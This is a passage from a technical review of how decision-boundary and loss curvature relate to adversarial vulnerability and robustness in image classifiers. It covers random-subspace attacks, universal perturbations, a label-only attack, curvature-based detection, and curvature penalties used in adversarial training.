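where g is the gradient of the loss. The loss Hessian therefore contains the boundary's curvature, but only along the boundary and only after division by the slope. Its top eigenvector often points across the boundary instead.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) use a more global measure. At each boundary point, they find the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely within one class's region. They do this for both classes and keep the smaller radius. The curvature of the whole boundary is 1 divided by the smallest of these radii. It is 0 for a flat boundary, 1/R for a sphere of radius R and 4 for the squashed circle.

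The two measures can differ because the ball measure depends on other nearby parts of the boundary as well as on local bending. If a class occupies the space between two parallel flat boundaries a distance of 1 apart, κ(t) is zero everywhere. But no ball between them can have a radius above 0.5, so the ball measure gives a curvature of 2.

### Perturbations within a random subspace

Fawzi and his co-authors used the ball measure to study attackers who can combine only m randomly chosen directions. With m = D this is an ordinary attack, and with m = 1 it is random noise of adjustable size.

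For a flat boundary, the best perturbation follows the part of the normal n that lies within the random subspace. That part is about √(m/D) long, so the attacker needs a perturbation about √(D/m) times as long as the shortest one in the full input space. The table applies this to a 224 × 224 colour image, which has D = 150,528 input values, and assumes that the boundary is 0.1 away, about the median distance that the best attacks found for an ordinary ResNet-50.

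| Random directions available | Factor √(D/m) | Length needed | Root-mean-square change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,528 (all) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| 1,505 (1%) | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0026 |
| 10 | 123 | 12.3 | 0.032 |
| 1 | 388 | 38.8 | 0.10 |

One grey level in an image file is about 0.004. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs less than one grey level per value, while noise in a single random direction (m = 1) is plainly visible. The factor for m = 1 also varies a lot between directions. With a flat boundary, half of all random directions require a perturbation more than 575 times as long as the shortest one.

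The theorem extends the √(D/m) rule to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The reason for the condition is that a perturbation in a random subspace runs mostly sideways. If the boundary is at distance r, the perturbation moves about √(D/m)·r along it, and over that distance the boundary shifts by about ½κr²D/m. This shift is small compared with r only if κr is much smaller than 2m/D. The theorem's version of the condition is

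κr ≤ 0.2m / (ζD)

for every class whose boundary is reasonably close. The factor ζ allows for unlucky choices of subspace. If the condition holds, the length needed is, with high probability, between about 0.9 and 1.5 times √(D/m)·r when m is large. The range is much wider when m is small.

The condition is strict. With the failure probability from the researchers' illustration, ζ is about 1.1 in the 1% case, so the smallest ball must have a radius at least 550 times the distance to the boundary. If that distance is 0.1, the radius must be at least 55. For m = 1, ζ is about 1,090 and the radius must be at least 80 million. Valid images form a cube whose longest diagonal is 388, so the theorem covers single random directions only if the boundary is practically flat.

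The main support for the rule in deep networks is therefore experimental. Fawzi and colleagues attacked 1,000 images per network, each within its own random subspace. They divided the length of the perturbation they needed by the length that the rule predicts from the shortest perturbation. A ratio of 1 means perfect agreement. The last column includes the standard deviation across images.

| Network | m/D = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
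|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 ± 0.34 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.10 ± 0.19 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.06 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |

The agreement is close, but both lengths came from an attack similar to DeepFool, and later work found that DeepFool overestimates distances on larger networks. If the attack overestimated the length of the shortest perturbation more than that of the restricted one, the true ratios would be higher. The table also has no results below 1% of the dimensions. For m = 10 and m = 1, the paper shows only one image, a cauliflower that is classified as an "artichoke" after each kind of perturbation.

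The subspace does not have to be completely random. In another demonstration, the researchers restricted the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", at random positions and sizes. The ratio d/m was 228, so the rule predicts a perturbation 15 times as long as the shortest one. The altered image looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple.

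The researchers also drew the boundary in planes containing the shortest perturbation and one random direction. It was almost straight except where the boundaries with two other classes met. Such junctions are sharp even for linear classifiers, which is why the theorem's condition applies to each pair of classes separately. The curvature in one of these drawings was low enough to meet the condition at m = 0.001D. But the condition limits the maximum curvature anywhere on the boundary, and a random plane would usually miss a rare curved direction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show cross-sections near a single image that range from flat to highly curved, depending on the plane.

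### Folds in the boundary of a ReLU network

The theorem assumes a smooth boundary, and a ReLU network doesn't have one. Its logits are piecewise linear, so the boundary consists of flat facets that meet at folds. The region on one side of a fold is a wedge, and no ball inside a wedge can touch its edge, so the largest ball there has radius zero and the ball measure of curvature is infinite. The local formula fails too, because the curvature is "everywhere either zero or undefined" (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018, *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*).

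Like the kinks in the loss, the folds can add up to a curve at a coarser scale, as the sides of a many-sided polygon approximate a circle. The √(D/m) rule can still hold with this kind of folding. Suppose that a smooth surface satisfying the curvature condition lies within a distance e of the folded boundary, and let r be the distance from the image to the boundary. A perturbation in a random subspace meets the boundary at a shallow angle, so moving the boundary by e changes the length needed by about √(D/m)·e, which is a fraction e/r of the total. The folds therefore matter little if they are shallow compared with r. Fawzi and his co-authors didn't measure how deep the folds were, but the close agreement in their experiments suggests that they had little effect.

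For ReLU networks, boundary curvature is measured using a finite difference of gradients in place of ∇²F, so the result depends on the step size, as it does when measuring the curvature of the loss.

### Curvature near real images

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature of the decision boundaries of two networks, LeNet and Network in Network (NiN), near 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they computed all the principal curvatures at the nearest boundary point they could find.

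Most of the 3,071 principal curvatures were close to zero. The researchers plot the average curvatures in order of size but don't set a threshold for "flat", so there is no exact count of flat directions. A few directions at each end of the plot had clearly positive or negative curvature. The researchers also cite a theoretical result that the largest principal curvatures in random networks grow exponentially with depth. Their findings are compatible with this result because it concerns only the most curved directions.

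The curvatures were also asymmetric. Near ordinary images, the boundary bent away from the image more than around it, so the nearest point of the other class's region was usually the tip of a bulge towards the image. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report the same bias for different networks and for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, the published version of the same work.

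This bias may explain why, in the 2016 experiments on ImageNet, perturbations in a random 1% of the dimensions were 4% longer than the rule predicts. If the boundary were flat, chance would make them only about 0.05% longer. A boundary that bends slightly away from the image would produce the larger increase, but so would a less effective attack within the subspace.

The boundary curved most in similar directions near different images. To find these shared directions, the researchers collected the directions of greatest curvature near 100 training images and extracted those that best summarised the collection. Near 1,000 unseen images, the boundary was much more curved along the extracted directions than along random ones. When displayed as images, the leading directions were small striped patches, like the edge detectors that image networks usually learn in their first layer.

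The first 200 common directions span 6.5% of the CIFAR-10 input space. The table gives the length of four kinds of perturbation after projection onto this subspace, as a fraction of their full length:

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| DeepFool perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Small shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |

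Noise within the subspace also caused many more errors than noise of the same size outside it, so the networks are unusually sensitive to the common curved directions. But these directions account for only part of an adversarial perturbation. By Pythagoras' theorem, a fraction of 0.64 means that 41% of the squared length is inside the subspace and 59% is outside.

The overlap is not obvious, because the shortest perturbation for an image is perpendicular to the boundary and so has no component along the directions in which the boundary curves at that point. But the subspace comes from other images, so a direction that runs along a curved boundary near one image must often point partly across the boundary near another.

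### A detector based on the sign of the curvature

The lopsided curvature suggests a test for adversarial examples. The other class's region bulges toward an ordinary image, so the boundary bends away from the image on average. A very small adversarial perturbation moves the image just inside the tip of the bulge, where the boundary bends around it. The average curvature should therefore change sign.

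Computing every principal curvature is too slow for large images, but the average can be estimated from a few random vectors. For a random unit vector v, the expected value of −vᵀT∇²F Tv/‖∇F‖ is proportional to the average principal curvature. Fawzi and colleagues estimate this expected value from Hessian-vector products and average the result over all the rival classes. They take the derivatives at the image, which avoids a search for the boundary but assumes that the boundary is close to the image.

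On CIFAR-10, the average curvature near the boundary had one sign for 97% of ordinary images and the other sign for 96% of perturbed ones with LeNet. With NiN, the figures were 94% and 93%. (The table that reports these results labels ordinary images positive and perturbed ones negative, while the text and the detection algorithm have it the other way round.)

On ImageNet, the detector was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet at the best threshold. Choosing the class whose boundary bends most strongly around a perturbed image also recovered the original label for 92% of perturbed images on GoogLeNet, 88% on CaffeNet and 74% on VGG-19.

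These tests used DeepFool perturbations, which barely cross the boundary. The detector became less accurate when the researchers made the perturbations two or five times longer, because the image then lies further from the tip of the bulge. Even a perturbation five times as long as DeepFool's can be hard to see, so an attacker who knows about the detector could use a longer one. The results are better evidence about the shape of the boundary than about the detector's value as a defence.

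### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single vector v that changes the predicted class of most images when added to them. The original algorithm for finding one builds it from DeepFool perturbations. For each image x in a training set, the algorithm checks whether adding the current v changes the predicted class. If not, it runs DeepFool from x + v, adds the result to v, and shrinks v if it exceeds the size limit. It stops when v fools enough of the images.

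Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, compared two explanations of why such vectors exist. One assumes that the boundary near each image is flat. If the shortest perturbations for different images lie almost entirely in a common subspace of m dimensions, and all have length 1, some vector of length at most about

√(2.72m) / δ

changes the label of all but a fraction δ of the images when it is either added or subtracted. The choice of sign is necessary. In a two-class linear classifier, a vector that pushes one class across the boundary pushes the other class further away from it.

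A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9, because its boundary normals are differences between ten weight vectors. The bound for fooling 80% of images is then about 25 times the distance to the boundary, compared with 55 times for random noise on CIFAR-10. In deep networks, the shortest perturbations span more than nine dimensions, so the bound is weaker. The flat model also doesn't explain why one vector with a fixed sign can fool most images.

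The other explanation uses curvature. Suppose that each image k is at the origin of its own coordinate xₖ, that all the images share one further coordinate y, and that image k has the logit gap

Fₖ = 1 − xₖ − 0.1y²

The shortest perturbation for each image is a step of 1 along its own xₖ, which does not affect the other images. Combining these steps for 100 images gives a vector of length 10. But a step of 3.2 along y makes every Fₖ negative, because 0.1 × 3.2² is about 1.02. A step of the same length in the opposite direction also works, since y² is the same for both signs. The boundary bends around every image along y, with a curvature of 0.2.

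The theorem generalises this example, again with the distance to the boundary set to 1. It has three premises:

1. Near each image, a quadratic formula for the boundary holds out to the full length of the universal perturbation.
2. For most directions v in some m-dimensional subspace, the boundary bends around the image at a rate of at least κ. This must hold for every direction in the plane that contains v and the image's shortest perturbation.
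3. The same subspace works for almost all images.

Here κ is the coefficient of the squared distance, which is 0.1 in the example. If all three premises hold, there is a universal perturbation of length at most

√(2 log(2/δ)/m) / κ + 1/√κ

that fools all but a fraction δ of the images, apart from a further allowance for directions that fail the second premise. With κ = 0.1, m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the bound is 5.6. The 1/√κ term is the sideways step from the example. The other term covers the chance that a random v also points partly away from the boundary, which becomes less of a problem as m grows.

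The experiments support these premises to different degrees. The researchers built a subspace for a CIFAR-10 LeNet from the directions with the most strongly positive average curvature near 100 training images. When its dimension was small, the average curvature along random directions within it was also positive near 1,000 unseen images. This supports the third premise, but supports the second only in part, because a positive average doesn't guarantee a minimum rate of bending in every relevant plane. The second premise is also stronger than necessary, since the example violates it (each Fₖ is exactly linear along xₖ) and still has a universal perturbation. The researchers checked the first premise only by drawing cross-sections, in which the original algorithm's universal perturbations followed strongly curved directions and random directions looked flat.

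The evidence supports the theorem's prediction better than its premises. The theorem predicts that random vectors from the curved subspace are universal perturbations, and these vectors fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. They were a fifth as long as the random noise needed to fool it on most images. The original algorithm reached a similar rate but needed at least 2,000 training images, while this method used 100. The flat model suggests building the subspace from the shortest perturbations, but random vectors from that subspace fooled the network on fewer images.

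Retraining a network on universal perturbations doesn't help much, perhaps because the subspace contains many nearly perpendicular ones and the network learns to resist only some of them. The subspace also helps explain why universal perturbations often work on other networks, since several directions in LeNet's curved subspace nearly matched directions in NiN's.

This explanation is compatible with the asymmetry near ordinary images, where the boundary bends away from the image on average, because a few curvatures can be strongly positive even when the average is negative. For example, if five principal curvatures are +2, thirty are −1 and the rest are zero, the average is negative, but the boundary still bends around the image along five directions.

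### The same directions carry accuracy

If a few directions make a network vulnerable, a defender might remove them from every image before classification. Jetley, Lord and Torr tested how this would affect accuracy. For each class, they found points on its boundaries with other classes, averaged the Hessians of the logit gap at those points, and ranked the eigenvectors of the average by eigenvalue, from most positive to most negative.

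Each strongly curved direction was associated with a class. One direction for the "frog" class on CIFAR-10 was a pattern of diamond stripes. Adding it faintly to an image of a deer made the network classify the image as a frog. The same happened with most other starting images, and subtracting the pattern had a similar effect. Changes along the most negatively curved directions moved images out of the class instead. Even large changes along flat directions had almost no effect on any class score.

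The researchers then projected each image onto the subspace spanned by a chosen set of directions. With a fairly small number of the most curved directions, the networks in many cases classified the projected images almost as accurately as the originals. With the same number of flat directions, they did much worse. The subspaces that preserved accuracy also contained most of the length of DeepFool, fast gradient sign and universal perturbations. Removing the vulnerable directions would therefore also remove what these networks use to recognise images.

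Jetley and colleagues also tested a common defence that removes fine detail from each image by shrinking it and enlarging it again. They computed DeepFool perturbations for an ordinary AlexNet on ImageNet, then applied them to the defended network at their original magnitude and at larger multiples of it.

| Image width after shrinking | Accuracy | Fooled at original size | Fooled at 5× | Fooled at 10× |
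|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 pixels (no shrinking) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 pixels | 55.8% | 32.8% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 pixels | 53.5% | 35.6% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 pixels | 48.1% | 41.7% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

The defence seems effective against the original perturbations, but their norm averaged only 0.24% of the image's. At ten times that size, they were still hard to see and fooled the defended networks on most images. These attacks weren't designed for the defended networks, and an attack that takes the shrinking into account can search directly among the directions that remain.

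These experiments removed directions from already-trained networks, so they don't show that every accurate network must be vulnerable. They also don't isolate boundary curvature. Jetley and colleagues left out the projection T for simplicity, so their averaged Hessian includes changes in slope across the boundary as well as bending along it. When they replaced the curved directions with the main directions among DeepFool perturbations, which use only gradients, the accuracy results were almost the same. In these networks, the directions of highest curvature are largely the same as the directions in which the scores change most.

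### Too linear or too curved

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attribute adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues write that vulnerability to universal perturbations comes, "on the contrary", from the large curvature of the decision boundary. The two claims concern different perturbations and different kinds of curvature, so they can both be true.

The linearity argument concerns a separate perturbation for each image. It requires the logits to change at a steady rate between the image and the boundary, so that one gradient step finds a useful direction, but it doesn't depend on how the boundary bends further to the side. For a single perturbation that works on many images, the curvature argument requires the boundary to bend around those images along shared directions, whether or not the logits are linear on the shortest path to the boundary.

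The logit gap Fₖ = 1 − xₖ − 0.1y² is consistent with both arguments. Its gradient at the image points along the xₖ axis, and a linear approximation gives the exact distance to the boundary. The gradient there has no component along y, so the universal perturbation in that direction exists only because of the curvature. Without the 0.1y² term, the shortest perturbation for each image would be unchanged, but no step along y would change a label.

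If a boundary is flat in most directions, random noise has to be much longer than the shortest perturbation to cross it, as the √(D/m) rule describes. The rule doesn't explain why that shortest distance is so small, and neither does the flatness of most directions or the curvature of a few. For a nearly linear logit gap, the distance is the gap divided by its slope, so the explanation has to come from how steep the network has become relative to its margins.

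The evidence for the curvature argument is also weaker than the quotation suggests. Random vectors from the curved subspace fool most images, but the same subspace contains many of the directions with steep slopes, so we can't attribute the whole effect to curvature. The clearest sign of curvature is that Jetley and colleagues found patterns that push images into the same class whether they are added or subtracted, whereas a linear score would rise in one case and fall in the other.

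### Curvature measurements in a label-only attack

Some attackers can submit images to a network but receive only its predicted label. They can't compute gradients, so they have to learn about the boundary by finding where the label changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, introduced an attack of this kind, DPAttack, in January 2026. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*.)

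DPAttack changes every input value by the same amount and searches for the best combination of signs:

1. Divide the image into small blocks and measure how much each spatial frequency varies between blocks.
2. Add random noise with the same mix of frequencies, and use the sign of the change at each pixel as the starting direction. This needs no queries to the network.
3. Find how far the image has to move in this direction before the label changes.
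4. Flip the signs of a group of neighbouring pixels, and keep the flip if it brings the boundary closer.
5. Repeat with smaller groups until the perturbation is within the limit or the queries run out.

The attack also tries several block sizes and an alternative starting pattern of coloured squares. It groups consecutive input values that have the same sign in the starting direction. With blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, an ImageNet image has about 11,000 of these runs, compared with about 150,000 input values.

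On a CIFAR-10 network, DPAttack with a well-chosen block size succeeded on 49.5% of images within 100 queries, compared with 31.5% for ADBA, an earlier attack that also flips signs. Within 500 queries the rates were 92.5% and 91.0%, so DPAttack's main advantage is a better start to the search.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of this advantage to curvature. They compared the points where different starting directions first reached the boundary of an ImageNet ResNet-50 and found that DPAttack's points had the highest "curvature", which they take as a sign that the search can shorten the perturbation faster from there. But their measure is the top eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, which at a two-class boundary of a ReLU network depends only on the slope of the logit gap (see the section on the Hessian). The last column gives the slope that would produce each eigenvalue.

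| Starting direction | Average top eigenvalue | Average ℓ2 distance | Equivalent slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPAttack, frequency noise | 68,502 | 28.9 | 523 |
| Gaussian noise | 58,736 | 49.4 | 485 |
| RayS | 58,167 | 147.8 | 482 |
| ADBA | 39,408 | 114.9 | 397 |

The distances show that DPAttack starts much closer to the original image, while the eigenvalues suggest only that the logit gap is somewhat steeper at its starting points.

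The eigenvalue looks unreliable here even as a measure of steepness. RayS and ADBA both start by brightening every pixel equally, so they should meet the boundary at the same place, yet their average eigenvalues differ by a factor of almost 1.5. That is a larger difference than between DPAttack and Gaussian noise. The researchers also used PyHessian, which they would have had to adapt to compute the Hessian with respect to the input instead of the weights.

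The paper's proof that DPAttack starts closer assumes that the boundary is flat. The distance to the boundary in a given direction is then the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that direction and the normal, so a starting direction better aligned with the gradient reaches the boundary sooner. To test whether curvature also helps, the researchers would have to restrict the Hessian to directions along the boundary and divide by the length of the gradient.

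## How adversarial training changes curvature

Adversarial training generates adversarial examples against the current network and trains the network to label them correctly. This moves the decision boundary away from the training images and makes the loss around them much less curved. Researchers disagree about whether the lower curvature causes the network's robustness to attacks.

### Curvature before and after

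In 2018, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the change in curvature on ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. They trained each network normally, then fine-tuned it on DeepFool examples for 20 passes through the CIFAR-10 data or 10 through SVHN. Comparing the same network before and after fine-tuning avoids differences that would come from separate training runs.

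They computed the eigenvalues of the input Hessian at 100 random test images with finite differences, sorted each image's eigenvalues, and averaged the sorted lists. Before adversarial fine-tuning, a few of the 3,072 eigenvalues were large. Fine-tuning shrank these sharply on both datasets. In plots of random cross-sections, the decision boundary was also further from the image and looked flatter after fine-tuning.

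Loss eigenvalues depend on the scale of the logits as well as on bending, so the drop could partly reflect less confident predictions. A comparison of attacks gives more direct evidence. The table shows the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255:

| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient sign, one step | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool, ℓ∞ version | 11.0% | 57.5% |
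| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

On the original network, recomputing the gradient makes a large difference, because the gradient at the image soon stops being a useful direction to follow. After fine-tuning, 20 steps lower accuracy by only 4.1 points more than one step does. With two classes, rescaling the logits doesn't change the sign of the gradient, so a change of scale alone wouldn't close the gap between one step and 20. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call it somewhat paradoxical that the fine-tuned network is more robust, yet simple attacks work on it almost as well as complex ones.

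With adversarial training, the average cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector rose from 0.43 to 0.90 over 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images. At a cosine of 0.90, the quadratic model's upper bound on the distance to the boundary is at most 1.11 times its lower bound, compared with 2.3 times at 0.43.

The rise in the cosine from 0.43 to 0.90 also suggests that fine-tuning removed curvature caused by nonlinearity in the logits. The cosine would be exactly 1 if the logits were linear and only two classes competed, and 0.90 is close to that. The original 0.43 suggests that this nonlinearity contributed much of the curvature before fine-tuning.

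### Lowering the curvature directly

These measurements show that curvature falls when robustness rises, but the drop could be a side effect. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks to have low curvature without showing them adversarial examples. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H. This sum equals the average of ‖Hz‖₂² over random vectors z with independent standard normal entries, so Hessian-vector products can estimate it.

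Random vectors are inefficient when only a few directions are strongly curved. CURE therefore uses a single direction that tends to have high curvature, the sign of the gradient scaled to length 1:

z = sign(g) / ‖sign(g)‖₂

The penalty is the squared change in the gradient over a step of length h in this direction:

‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖₂²

Training minimises the ordinary loss plus γ times this penalty, with γ = 4 for ResNet-18 and 8 for a Wide ResNet. Fine-tuning lasts 20 passes through the data, and h rises from 0 to 1.5 over the first five.

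The paper gives pixel values on a scale from 0 to 255. On that scale, a step of 1.5 spread over 3,072 values changes each by 0.03 grey levels. If the images were scaled from 0 to 1, the change would be 6.9 grey levels, close to the attack limit of 8. The 0-to-1 scale fits the paper's stated aim of measuring curvature at the scale of an attack.

The table shows the CIFAR-10 results under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the figures for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues instead of training matching networks.

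| Network and test images | Normal training | CURE | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean | 94.9% | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| ResNet-18, attacked | 0.0% | 36.3% | 43.7% |
| Wide ResNet, clean | 94.6% | 83.1% | 87.3% |
| Wide ResNet, attacked | 0.0% | 41.4% | 45.8% |

CURE achieved most of the robustness of adversarial training on both networks. On SVHN, with perturbations limited to 12/255, accuracy was 28.4% with CURE, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training. CURE's penalty needs two backward passes, while a strong attack used for training needs around ten.

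Increasing PGD to 40 or 100 steps lowered the Wide ResNet's accuracy only from 41.4% to 41.1%. SPSA, which doesn't use the network's gradients, left accuracy higher, at 44.5%, so there was no clear sign of gradient masking. These checks predate AutoAttack.

CURE is good evidence that a network can become robust without training on adversarial examples, but it doesn't isolate the effect of curvature. When the network classifies an image x with near certainty, the gradient at x is almost zero, so CURE's penalty is close to ‖∇L(x + hz)‖₂², which measures the slope at a neighbouring point.

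The penalty can directly reward a larger distance to the boundary, even when neither the logits nor the boundary bends. For a linear classifier whose logit gap has slope 1, with h = 3, the penalty is 0.013 if the boundary is 5 away from the image and 0.00004 if it is 8 away. The fall in measured curvature that accompanied the rise in robust accuracy during CURE training could therefore reflect less bending, a larger distance to the boundary, or both.

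### Penalties on departures from linearity

Other penalties compare the loss with a straight line. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), Qin, Martens and colleagues search the allowed box for the point where the loss differs most from its linear approximation at the image, then penalise that difference. Finding the point takes several gradient steps. ELLE, which Rocamora, Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, avoids the search by choosing two random points a and b in the box and a random point between them:

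( L((1 − t)a + tb) − (1 − t)L(a) − tL(b) )²

Here t is a random number between 0 and 1. The penalty is zero if the loss is linear between a and b. If the loss is quadratic with Hessian H, the expression inside the outer brackets equals −½t(1 − t)(b − a)ᵀH(b − a), so ELLE penalises curvature using only three values of the loss. Because the directions b − a are random, ELLE mostly measures average curvature and gives little weight to the few directions an attack is most likely to use.

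ELLE networks remain robust under AutoAttack, but less so than networks given ordinary adversarial training. In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) compared many training methods on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet-18. ELLE networks classified 83.7% of clean images correctly and 40.6% under AutoAttack at 8/255, while networks trained on ten-step PGD examples classified 79.4% and 46.2% correctly. The comparison may understate ELLE's performance, because it used a penalty weight of 1,000 and ELLE's developers recommend 4,000 to 20,000 for the best results.

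Second-order adversarial regularisation (SOAR; Ma, Faghri and colleagues, 2021) derives its penalty from the second-order Taylor expansion of the worst-case loss, so it penalises both the gradient and the Hessian. Teymourian and colleagues don't count SOAR or CURE as fast training methods and don't include either in their comparison.

### Networks whose curvature doesn't match their robustness

Yao and colleagues found evidence against a simple link between curvature and robustness. They trained the same CIFAR-10 architecture without adversarial examples at eight batch sizes, including the two compared in the section on the Hessian. The table gives averages over test images for five of the eight networks, and their accuracy after one sign step of 0.02.

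| Batch size | Top eigenvalue of H | Gradient length | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 235 | 23.6 | 31.2% |
| 128 | 128 | 14.0 | 25.2% |
| 512 | 100 | 10.4 | 12.9% |
| 1,024 | 147 | 13.3 | 8.4% |
| 2,048 | 240 | 18.1 | 3.8% |

As batch size increased to 512, the top eigenvalue, the gradient and the accuracy on attacked images all fell. If flatter networks were more robust, that accuracy should have risen. The networks trained with batch sizes of 32 and 2,048 had almost the same top eigenvalue and similar clean accuracy (76.8% and 77.3%), but one classified eight times as many attacked images correctly as the other.

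This result doesn't directly contradict the CURE experiment, because the two studies measured different kinds of curvature. Yao and colleagues computed exact second derivatives, which leave out the ReLU kinks, while Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used finite differences, which include them. The exact eigenvalue also depends heavily on the network's confidence. On the training images, which these networks had fitted almost perfectly, the average top eigenvalue was between 1.4 and 5.2 for all eight batch sizes. On test images it was between 100 and 240.

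Low curvature can't be sufficient for robustness in any case, since a linear classifier has no curvature in its logits and is still easy to fool. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, give a condition that includes the missing quantities. Let F be the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, and let J and H_F be the gradient and Hessian of F. Under the quadratic model, the label stays the same for every allowed perturbation r if

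|Jr + ½rᵀH_F r| < F(x)

Slope and curvature both have to be small relative to the margin F(x). Even with zero curvature, a large enough slope breaks the condition. The causal claim is therefore plausible only in a narrower form, which is that less upward curvature in the loss puts the boundary further away when the slope and margin are fixed. For example, if the loss has slope 1 and has to rise by 1, reducing the top eigenvalue from 10 to 1 raises the lower bound on the distance from 0.36 to 0.73.

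Flatness with respect to the weights seems to be less informative about robustness than flatness with respect to the pixels. Yu and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 ResNets with about 90% clean accuracy, one trained normally and the other adversarially. An ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 reduced their accuracies to 0.0% and 44.7%, respectively. Plots of the loss against the weights showed no obvious difference between the networks, but plots against the pixels showed a narrow valley around the image for the ordinary network and a wide one for the robust network. However, Yao and colleagues found that the Hessian with respect to the weights had smaller eigenvalues after adversarial training, so the weight-space plots may have missed a change.

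### Catastrophic overfitting

Training on ten-step PGD examples takes 11 forward and 11 backward passes per batch of images, while training on one-step examples takes two of each. One-step training would therefore take much less computation if it worked reliably. In *Fast is better than free* (2020), Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that it can work if the attack starts at a random point in the box, but they also identified a sudden failure that researchers now call catastrophic overfitting.

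When this happens, accuracy under multi-step attacks falls to almost zero within a few passes through the data, often within one. Accuracy under the one-step attack rises at the same time, sometimes above clean accuracy. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 against a one-step sign attack with a random start correctly classified, on average, 84.1% of clean images, 92.1% of images after a one-step attack, and 0.06% under ten-step PGD.

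The network has learned to bend the loss so that the training attack steps over the dangerous region. Suppose that moving every pixel a grey levels in the sign direction raises the loss by

0.8a − 0.1a²

The rise in loss peaks at 1.6 when a = 4 and returns to zero at a = 8. A one-step attack with a limit of 8/255 lands at a = 8, so it does not increase the loss. PGD with a step of two grey levels reaches the peak after two steps. On a ReLU network, only the kinks can make the loss bend downward in this way.

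Teymourian and colleagues observed a similar pattern by attacking a failed network with sign steps of different sizes. The network, which had been trained with a limit of 8/255, resisted steps of 6/255 unexpectedly well, but its accuracy dropped sharply at 2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting" and attribute it to training examples that all lie about the same distance from the original images.

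Once the loss surface has become curved, one-step training tends to make the problem worse. The attack now produces examples with a lower loss than the starting image, so training on them does little to correct the network's mistakes on inputs between the two. Most one-step methods can't recover after this point.

### Gradient alignment

If the bending causes the failure, a penalty on it should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed such a penalty in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). Their measure, GradAlign, is the cosine between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in the box:

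cos(∇L(x), ∇L(x + η))

where each entry of η is uniform between −ε and ε. A cosine of 1 means that the two gradients have the same direction. Training adds λ(1 − GradAlign) to the loss on one-step adversarial examples, with λ = 0.2. Multiplying the loss by a constant leaves the cosine unchanged, so the network can't reduce this penalty that way, as it can with CURE's.

With these settings, GradAlign prevented catastrophic overfitting on all four convolutional architectures in Teymourian and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with accuracy under AutoAttack between 42.4% and 43.6%. It was less reliable on CIFAR-100 with a Wide ResNet, where robust accuracy averaged 7.7% with a standard deviation of 10.8 points over three runs, so at least one run must have failed. A larger λ might have helped, but Teymourian and colleagues kept it at 0.2, the value GradAlign's developers chose for CIFAR.

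### Measuring alignment without extra gradients

SORA, short for Second-Order Adaptive, monitors the bending of the loss without penalising it. Its alignment measure, PertAlign, compares the gradient at a random starting point x′ with the gradient at the adversarial example made from it:

cos(∇L(x′), ∇L(x′ + αv))

Here v is the sign of the gradient at x′ and α is the step size. The measure adds almost no computation to one-step training, which already computes the gradient at x′ to make the adversarial example. Training also backpropagates through the network at x′ + αv to update the weights, and continuing that pass back to the pixels gives the other gradient.

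Its link to the Hessian follows from the approximation g + αHv for the gradient after the step. The part of αHv that is parallel to g only changes the gradient's length. The perpendicular part, α(Hv)⊥, turns the gradient by an angle of about α‖(Hv)⊥‖₂/‖g‖₂. For a small angle θ, 1 − cos θ is about θ²/2, so

1 − PertAlign ≈ α²‖(Hv)⊥‖₂² / (2‖g‖₂²)

The worked example from the section on the Hessian has g = (1, 0.2) and H = diag(1, 10), so v is (1, 1) and Hv is (1, 10). A step of α = 0.01 changes the gradient to (1.01, 0.3). The exact value of 1 − PertAlign is 0.0042, and the formula gives 0.0044.

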